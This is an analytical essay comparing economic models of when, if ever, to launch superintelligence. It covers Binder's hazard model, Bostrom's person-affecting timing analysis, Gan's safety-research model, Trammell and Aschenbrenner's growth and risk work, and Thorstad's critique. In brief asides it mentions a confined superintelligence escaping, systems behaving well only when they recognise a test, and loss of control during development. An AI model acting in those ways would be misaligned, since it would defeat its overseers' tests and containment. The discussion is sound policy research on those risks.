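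If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a government that puts its own danger at 1% a year would launch after 8 years, when the risk is 9%. But if humanity's background hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity would do best to wait 30 years, until the risk is 1%. Launching after 8 years instead would reduce its chance of success from 96% to 90%. The governments that enforce a prohibition could therefore each have reason to break it decades too soon, especially in an international crisis.

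Binder adds that publishing safety techniques could make matters worse. If a new technique reduced launch risk from 12% to 8%, the risk would be low enough for the threatened government to launch but still far too high for humanity. In the model, however, the technique does no harm, because the government would otherwise have waited about three years and launched at 9% risk. Publishing it raises total risk only if something else, such as a treaty or an end to the crisis, would have delayed the launch for longer.

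Safer methods can also lead a developer to build something more powerful. *Notes on risk compensation* models an AI company that decides how capable a system to release after others have done the safety work. Because each increase in capability is now less risky, the company increases capability further, and the chance of survival can fall even though a system of any given capability has become safer. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements did make each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly. The effect also disappears when a company cannot increase capability further, so a well-enforced legal cap would prevent it while the cap lasted.

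### Whether time produces safety

A ban on superintelligence would not by itself lead anyone to work on safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that extra time is valuable only if research during that time produces protection, and that nobody has measured how much protection research provides.

Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate all software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. If it used all its computing power for safety research instead, the hazard from a given AI model would halve every 2.9 months.

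At Binder's rate of 10% a year, launch risk halves about every seven years, almost 30 times more slowly than Gan's hazard. The two models measure different things: Gan's hazard is the monthly danger from running and improving AI, while Binder's is the risk of a single launch. Even so, a gap this wide is a reason not to rely on any particular value of δ.

How a company uses a pause matters as much as how long the pause lasts. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, it learns nothing that makes later models safer, and its existing models remain a danger. In one of Gan's alternatives, the company first does only safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. By then it has more computing power, so that path takes a smaller share, and the rest goes to more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity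 that would let the company meet both a cap on monthly hazard and a 12-month limit on delay.

Progress could be slower in a tool-only period, because researchers would have no superintelligence to study, and perhaps nothing close to one. Gan finds that early safety work helps less if it loses value as models change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise predicts that research will become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, when researchers can be more confident they are experimenting on the right kind of system. A long prohibition might therefore do little to improve safety in its early decades.

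Launch risk could even rise. The same author warns that an overhang of cheap hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some too poor to employ safety teams. In that case p would fall, and every year of delay would make things worse in both respects.

### What superintelligence would do about other risks

Binder's assumption that a successful launch ends all background risk makes waiting look more expensive than it may be. Suppose a successful launch only reduces the background hazard from λ to μ. The chance that humanity survives until some distant date D is then

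W(t) = p(t) · e^(−λt) · e^(−μ(D − t))

and the condition for waiting becomes

p′/p > λ − μ

The background hazard is a reason to hurry only to the extent that superintelligence would remove it. In the example with a 1% hazard, the best wait rises from 8 years to 14 if superintelligence would remove only half of the hazard. If it would remove none, people should wait for as long as launch risk keeps falling. Sandberg similarly concludes that humanity may want to postpone indefinitely any transition that leaves state risks unchanged.

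Bostrom expects a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks by devising countermeasures or by settling people in space. He expects wars and arms races to end if a single body comes to govern the world. If several rival governments each had a superintelligence, they could still fight one another, possibly with more destructive weapons than they have now.

### Never building it

If the background hazard stays above some positive minimum, the chance of surviving without superintelligence approaches zero over time. Binder concludes that humanity should eventually launch a superintelligence, however dangerous it is, because any chance of success is better than none.

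The same reasoning limits how long people should wait. A launch today succeeds with probability p₀, so the chance of surviving the wait should never fall below p₀, even if waiting would make superintelligence perfectly safe. At a constant annual hazard λ, the limit is ln(1/p₀)/λ. If p₀ is 80%, that is 223 years at a hazard of 0.1% and 22 years at 1%.

Binder's conclusion follows only if the years before a launch have no value of their own. At a constant extinction risk of one in a million a year, humanity would last a million years on average without superintelligence, but in the model that outcome is no better than extinction tomorrow. Someone who values those years could reasonably refuse a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

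The conclusion also fails if the hazard keeps falling quickly enough, as in Ord's example of a 1% risk per century that drops by a tenth each century. Humanity would then have a better than 90% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence, compared with at most 80% if it launched superintelligence at a risk that never fell below 20%. This would amount to achieving existential security during the wait.

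### A changing background hazard

Vaccines, treaties and better defences could reduce the background hazard during the wait, while new weapons could increase it. Which is more likely depends partly on whether danger comes from the passing of time or from technological progress. The table shows how each case changes the best length of wait when launch risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year.

| Background hazard at the start | Hazard falls 5% a year | Hazard is constant | Hazard rises 5% a year |
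|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 60 years (98%) | 30 years (96%) | 20 years (94%) |
| 1% a year | 15 years (86%) | 8 years (84%) | 5 years (83%) |

A falling hazard roughly doubles the best wait in both rows, because each year of waiting adds less risk than the one before, so a smaller gain in safety is enough to justify it. If the hazard fell as fast as launch risk, waiting a little longer would always lower total risk, although the reduction would soon be negligible.

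Uncertainty about a constant hazard has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1% a year. Each year without a catastrophe makes the lower rate slightly more probable, so the expected hazard falls. The best wait is then 14.5 years, about half a year longer than if the rate were known to be the average of the two.

Binder's condition compares each moment only with the next, so people who applied it year by year could launch too early. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for ten years, while governments build defences against engineered pathogens, and 0.1% a year after that. The condition would no longer hold after 8 years, and launching then would give an 84% chance of success. Waiting until year 30, through two more years at the higher hazard and twenty at the lower, would give an 88% chance, judged from the start.

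## Counting the deaths of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* gives these deaths no weight because they don't threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats them as the main harm of waiting. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure ageing, and people who died during a long deliberation would miss the cure. In his models, the best delay is rarely more than a few years unless superintelligence is very dangerous at the start.

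The paper takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, so it treats the loss of all later generations as the worst thing about extinction. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he had already noted in his 2014 book that the person-affecting view favours speed.

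### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

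(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

He therefore rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient could die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. The patient might also do well to wait for a better surgeon.

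### Waiting for safer methods

To find the best wait, Bostrom gives people a constant death rate m₀ before launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. The average person's remaining life expectancy, if the launch happens at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest when launch risk has fallen to

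p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is almost the same as Binder's λ/(λ + δ), with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard. But a death rate of 2.5% is 25 times a background hazard of 0.1%. If research cuts launch risk by a tenth each year, using the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1% to 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait then falls from about 30 years to eight months.

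| Yearly cut in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

For most initial levels of risk, the longest waits come at moderate rates of progress, because fast research is soon complete and slow research saves too few lives to make up for the deaths during the wait.

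The simple model's constant death rate overstates how many people alive today would die during a short wait. The model uses 2.5% a year, but the actual rate is about 0.75%, or 62 million deaths a year at 170,000 a day. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths early. It implies that 22% of people alive today would die within ten years, when the true figure is under 10%. If the death rate instead starts at 0.75% and rises slowly as today's population ages, the best wait from a 20% starting risk increases from eight months to roughly ten years.

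### Discounting and diminishing returns

Many people care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth about 33 years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, so the highest risk worth taking in the go/no-go comparison drops from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom also allows for life being better after a successful launch, which shortens the wait, and for diminishing returns to extra years, which lengthens it. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. He represents this with the utility function

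u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life and γ is 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling x then raises its value by only 67%, so the coin flip is a bad bet. The table adds these changes one at a time, with research cutting launch risk by 10% a year.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
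| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits change only moderately. Even with diminishing returns, the model launches when the chance of killing everyone is still about 20%.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and ill are less able to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little value would launch much later. Bostrom suspects this opinion reflects the poor health of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining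 year for excellent health.

### A short pause once the system exists

Researchers who have a finished system can run it in confinement, look for failures and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress on safety just after the system exists, followed by diminishing returns. One of his eight scenarios has these stages:

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in launch risk |
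|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 10% |
| First months of work on it | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The next year | 1 year | 25% |
| The years after that | 5 years | 10% |
| From then on | no limit | 2% |

The first 1.3 years of work on the finished system remove almost half of the remaining risk. Removing that much at the earlier rate would take about six years. The best pause before launch is 3.6 months if the initial risk was 20%, 1.3 years if it was 50%, and 3 years if it was 80%.

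Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his results because stages end at those points and progress suddenly slows. The recommended length of a pause therefore depends largely on the stage lengths he assumed, for which he has no data. His argument that a year of research is worth more once the system exists is more convincing than any of the durations.

If the starting risk is 20% and a planner could also shorten the five years before the system exists, her best choice in the model is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is nearly the opposite of a tool-only period, in which people would deliberate before anyone built the system.

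The advice assumes that a system poses no threat before it is launched. In Gan's model, by contrast, the danger accumulates while a company runs and improves its AI internally. If a confined superintelligence could escape, or its owners could not resist using it, the safest time to pause would be before building it.

### When death rates change

If weaker AI systems made the world so dangerous that the death rate doubled to 5% a year once the system existed, the best pause in the same scenario would fall from 3 years to 1.3 years for a starting risk of 80%. It would not change for a starting risk of 20% or 50%.

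A medical breakthrough would instead lengthen the best pause. If the death rate without superintelligence fell to 1 in 1,400 a year at that point, the best pause would rise from 3.6 months to 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 1.3 years to about 6 years for a starting risk of 50%. With slower safety research, a discount rate of 1.5% and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause could reach 34 years.

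People would not even need to have the treatment yet. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than ten years does at today's rates. A tool-only period in which AI greatly slowed ageing would therefore remove much of the person-affecting case against waiting. He thinks a quick fall in death rates is unlikely, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people.

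### Launching on evidence instead of a date

In the models so far, the planner knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also models a planner who doesn't know, and who starts by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, she tests the system. It fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, and she updates her estimate by Bayes' rule. If she could run one test before any safety work, a pass would lower her average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

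Her best plan is then to launch or keep working depending on the test results so far. In the five-year scenario above, the expected pause ranges from about five months, if the system's true initial risk was 1%, to more than five years if it was 99%. On average, tests lengthen the pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because a run of passes makes further waiting unnecessary, though the risk is slightly higher.

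The tests can expose a terrible system but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. As Bostrom stresses, they help only if decision-makers act on the results. The model also does not include systems that behave well only because they recognise a test.

### How a pause can backfire

A real pause may be much worse than the ideal one. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits.

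Some risks come from bad timing or design. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If people ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, those who gave them lose credibility. Badly written rules can produce paperwork that crowds out safety work.

Other failures would move the danger elsewhere. Development could continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Talk of a pause could convince governments that AI is a strategic prize, and accusations of cheating on an international agreement could lead to conflict.

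A campaign could also turn some supporters to violence, polarise the public, or provoke AI companies into sidelining safety researchers. A pause that caused a recession could make people more pessimistic and more hostile to one another.

The remaining dangers grow with the length of the pause. Background risk would keep accumulating. An overhang could also build up, until perhaps even ordinary computers could run a superintelligence. The authorities that enforced the pause could become totalitarian. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, for example, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

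Bostrom gives no probabilities for these. Some are unlikely to occur together, since a ban strict enough to become permanent would be difficult to evade. He is least worried about a leading company pausing to use up its head start, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A tool-only period would be an internationally agreed prohibition, the kind of pause he considers most likely to become permanent. But if it had good verification and no military exemption, it could avoid some of the dangers of a ban by one government.

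### The impersonal view

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that on an impersonal view safety matters far more than speed. He began by estimating how much is lost through delay. If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10^13 stars and each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

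Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay people could realistically cause would lose only a tiny fraction of the value of settling them. Extinction would lose all of it. In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Toby Ord's estimate of the loss from each year of delay implies that the same cut would be worth a delay of about 50 million years. On this view, background risk is the only serious reason to hurry.

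The essay also considered a person-affecting utilitarian. If nobody alive would live to see the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, which would make it one very important problem among several. But Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below about 1%. People alive today would gain so much from it that even a small chance would be a reason for speed, and the person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe.

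### Objections and replies

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, it drew many objections, most of them to its ethical starting point. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want more than long, pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, and they want the world to continue and to be one they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that he was working out what one ethical view implies, not defending it as the whole truth. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one.

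Another commenter objected that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true but does not fully answer the objection, because a government can give future people less weight and still give them some. The commenter gave the example of a world where everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, which almost any politician would call a catastrophe.

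The 97% threshold drew the sharpest criticism. The risk can mean the expected share of humanity that dies, according to a footnote in the paper. One reader concluded that the simple model would also justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out fairness and diminishing returns, and killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead. He is right about the 97% figure, but risks of around 20% are still acceptable in his more cautious models.

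Even a little concern for future generations makes the preferred wait much longer. One commenter ran the model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

Others questioned the assumption that everyone would share the benefits. If a few people controlled the superintelligence, most of humanity might not get 1,400 good years, and some might suffer fates worse than death. Several asked how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait but didn't estimate how likely that progress is, which is a serious gap in a paper that depends so much on death rates.

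He also wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it, in *full speed ahead*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. This reading is understandable, because the final slogan recommends moving quickly.

### Months, decades and centuries

The table compares the two views for a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The life expectancies use Bostrom's constant death rate, without discounting. Humanity's chances come from Binder's model with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

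| Wait | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people alive today | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 1 year | 18% | 1,120 years | 82% |
| 10 years | 7% | 1,020 years | 92% |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 680 years | 96% |
| 100 years | under 0.001% | 150 years | 90% |
| 300 years | close to zero | 40 years | 74% |

Deliberating for several months is easy to justify on either view, provided that safety research continues, because people alive today lose almost nothing and humanity's chances improve.

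The views diverge when the wait lasts decades. A ten-year wait reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by 9%, or less with realistic death rates, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 8%. Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight should accept that trade. A 30-year wait is close to the best choice on the impersonal view, but it reduces present people's life expectancy by about 40%. They would have reason to accept it only if superintelligence started out much more dangerous, if they discounted the distant future, or if medicine slowed ageing in the meantime.

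Hardly anyone alive today would live to see the end of a deliberation that lasted centuries, so it is unacceptable on the person-affecting view unless people stop dying of old age. On the impersonal view, the delay itself hardly matters, but with a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chances would be worse after 300 years of waiting than if it launched superintelligence at once.

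## Whether risk grows with time or with technological progress

Binder and Bostrom both treat the risk of waiting as a rate per year. But if much of the background risk comes from what people know how to do, slowing technological progress could keep humanity at a dangerous level of technology for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that existential risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero, and that this rate could easily be high. Their argument applies only partly to a tool-only period, which would halt one technology and let the others advance.

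### Risk at each level of technology

In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin by assuming that the hazard rate, h, depends only on the level of technology, A. That level includes knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons and pathogens, and also of how to deter attacks and make vaccines. Technology keeps advancing, so society passes through each level exactly once. The hazard rate added up over all future years is

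H = ∫ h(A) dt

Let s be the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Society then takes dA/s years to cross a small step dA, which means that the same total can be added up by level instead of by year:

H = ∫ (h(A)/s) dA

Each level of technology adds risk equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends at that level. If technology advances twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level and runs half the risk.

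Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and, at the usual speed of progress, rises by 2% of its value each year. Over 20 years, the cumulative hazard H is about 2.5%. At double speed, society reaches the same level of technology in ten years, and H is about 1.2%. People living through the acceleration might think it a mistake, because they would see the hazard rate rising faster than before.

Acceleration lowers total risk in this way only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for H to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress changes only when it happens. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make H finite when it would otherwise be infinite. For example, if the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, catastrophe is certain when technology grows by a constant amount each year, but humanity has a chance of surviving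 when technology grows by a constant percentage.

Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually, since the hazard rate never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be lower than it is now, but people would have to relive the following century's nuclear standoffs and new biotechnology. If the century were repeated enough times, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

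Even if catastrophe is certain eventually, it can still be a long way off. One objection in the discussion of the EA Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* is that speeding up may be unwise if the coming peak of risk is high enough, as it could be with advanced AI. Suppose that crossing the peak, even at the fastest speed, would add 0.2 to H, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. If people stopped short of the peak and faced a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, they would take 200 years to accumulate the same risk.

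### Why richer societies might be safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner, in effect a government, that can buy safety. Technology sets the most that society could consume. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of that and gives up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

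h = c · A^α · x^β

where c, α and β are positive constants. For a given x, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. But β is larger than α, so if society kept its consumption fixed and spent every gain from technology on safety, the hazard rate would fall.

The planner discounts the future and may care little about humanity's long-term survival. While society is poor, extra consumption is valuable and there is less to lose, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and their lives become more worth protecting. Eventually the planner gives up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

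Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an additional unit of consumption by more than 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume 1.5%, a central estimate from macroeconomics. If the figure is 1% or less, the hazard rate levels off or falls too slowly, and even ideal policy cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe. Faster growth can also reduce risk before the growth occurs, because a planner who expects a richer future has more reason to protect it now.

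In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year. It peaks around 2049 at just under 0.2%, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from the present onwards. They chose some of the constants to make the graph clear, so the peak date is not a forecast. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because in the long run the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years.

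In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to 65.7%. In Binder's model with a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting one year raises humanity's chance of success by nearly two percentage points. If those numbers are roughly right, governments could slow all technology by several years to gain one more year of safety research and still improve humanity's chances overall.

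### When safety improves on its own schedule

These results assume that acceleration brings safety forward along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as time passes:

h = A/(1 + t)²

The shrinking factor represents policies and protective tools that improve each year, however fast the rest of technology advances. Suppose technology grows slowly, as (1 + t)^0.5. The hazard rate then falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5, H is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5, H is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. Dividing the hazard rate by 100 at every moment would raise the chance of survival to 98% in the slow case but leave it at zero in the fast one.

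The example is artificial, but much of the safety in a tool-only period would depend on work that technology cannot easily speed up. AI tools might help a biologist finish a project in a month instead of a year, but two rival governments could still need a decade to trust each other's inspectors.

The best response may be to change the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Since people know so little about that, he suggests either learning more about the connection or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence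 of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years' head start for safer technologies could be quite valuable.

### Danger from the experiment itself

Some risks come from making a discovery, not from living with it afterwards. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of research in an advanced virology laboratory and of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They represent this transition risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

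h = f(A) · s^ζ

Here f(A) is the danger of the experiments at a given level of technology, and ζ measures how steeply danger rises with speed. Dividing by s, as before, gives the risk at each level, f(A) · s^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, in which each experiment has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe. Running an experiment in 2030 instead of 2040 changes the date of the danger but not its size. If ζ is greater than 1, experiments are more dangerous when many run at the same time, so faster progress raises the total risk. If people never run an experiment, they avoid its risk entirely.

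Policy makes this result less clear because a planner spends more on safety when danger rises. Acceleration can then reduce total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. But this depends on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses protects against accidents at any number of laboratories, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates the savings from running experiments together.

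Most real situations involve both state risk and transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025 version, quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy*, 2026) find that when both are present, the safest growth rate may be limited, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. To see why, suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year, experiments add 0.4% a year at today's speed, and ζ is 2. The table gives the risk from making the progress that now takes one year.

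| Speed of progress | Time needed | State risk | Risk from experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Half | 2 years | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| A quarter | 4 years | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| A tenth | 10 years | 1.0% | 0.04% | 1.04% |

Half speed is safest in this case. 2PM nevertheless concludes that when danger already exists, pausing only increases exposure. That is true of state risk if progress would eventually reduce it, but a pause can also avoid dangerous experiments or give people time to make them safer.

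### Whether the dangerous period will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the period. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that risk will fall in this way. In *High risk, low reward*, he shows that the case for treating existential risk as overwhelmingly important depends on the dangerous period being short and the risk after it being very low.

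He considers an action that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 extra centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, it is worth less than half a century, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long.

People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doubts it would soon offer much protection against engineered pathogens or hostile AI.

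He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for an eventual drop in risk, but he has several objections to the 2020 version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that version, danger comes from consumption, whereas the dangers of bioterrorism and AI come mainly from technology. Safety research can also create new risks. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. Governments may also spend far too little on safety, because each would prefer that others pay for protection that benefits everyone.

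Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It addresses the first objection, since technology raises the hazard rate directly in the new model. But it still assumes ideal policy, and they accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefits of acceleration. Nuclear arms control is a discouraging example, because the United States and Russia are richer than when they signed New START in 2010 but have let it expire without a replacement.

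Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the dangerous period, saying in a footnote that the question would need more space. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) presented the paper on the EA Forum, where a commenter called Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another commenter, titotal, calculated that an AI that permanently halved a risk of 20% per century would raise the expected value of the future only from four centuries of human life to nine. The AI would have to eliminate nearly all risk to produce a much larger gain.

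Wei Dai replied that a risk of 10% per century is unlikely to last forever. Once a civilisation has developed almost every possible technology, it could build defences against all known threats without worrying that a new invention would defeat them. Dai guessed there is perhaps a 20% chance that some threat has no affordable defence. Even if Dai is right, the argument offers little reassurance to people planning to wait a few decades, because they would still be inventing new technologies.

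A different reply, about how people count risk, comes from a commenter on *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a forum post about another of Thorstad's papers. The commenter compared much human-made risk to the danger of falling off a boat while putting up a sail, which the crew has to do only once. Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of disaster and nothing else is dangerous, but nobody knows when the attempt will happen.

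The commenter used a standard rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet. This gives a one in three chance of an attempt in the next century, and so a risk of about 17%. The risk then declines gradually, but is still about 0.01% in a century 10,000 years from now. The danger seems to have no clear end when it is counted by century, even though it comes from a single event and disappears afterwards.

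Another commenter objected that the invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but left a lasting danger. The first commenter agreed that nuclear war is a state risk, and argued only that most of the risk from AI comes from the transition. *State vs. step risk* goes further and infers that, because most existential risk is human-made, most of it comes from transitions. This inference is too quick, since nuclear war is both human-made and a state risk.

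The sail comparison shows why delay does not necessarily multiply the risk of launching superintelligence. People who waited a century would still face that risk only once, and they might have reduced it by then. The comparison cannot show that a successful launch would make humanity safe.

### What drives each hazard in a tool-only period

A prohibition on superintelligence resembles the safety policy in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which can include bans on dangerous production methods. It would not be stagnation in their sense, because other technologies would keep advancing, though probably more slowly than with a superintelligence doing research. They write that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, and one of the main benefits they see in growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

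The other hazards would respond differently to the wait. Asteroid risk comes purely from the passing of time, and is tiny. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites Ord's estimate of about one in a million per century. For deliberate attacks, the annual hazard rate is roughly

h = n · u · q

where n is the number of people or governments able to attack, u is the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and q is the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. If 1,000 people could release a dangerous pathogen, each had a one in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeded, the hazard rate would be 0.1% a year. Giving the same ability to 10,000 people would raise it to 1%.

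Wider access increases n. New knowledge can increase q by making attacks deadlier, or reduce it by improving defences. If access and knowledge stay the same, the hazard rate is constant and cumulative risk grows only with time.

| Hazard | Main driver | Other drivers | Effect of freezing all technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Years spent among nuclear-armed rivals | New knowledge, such as ways to find hidden weapons | Risk keeps accumulating at about the same rate |
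| Engineered pathogens | New knowledge and wider access | Years, once people have the ability | The hazard rate rises more slowly, but does not fall to zero |
| AI misuse | Wider access to capable systems | New knowledge that makes systems more capable | Existing systems remain available and can still spread |

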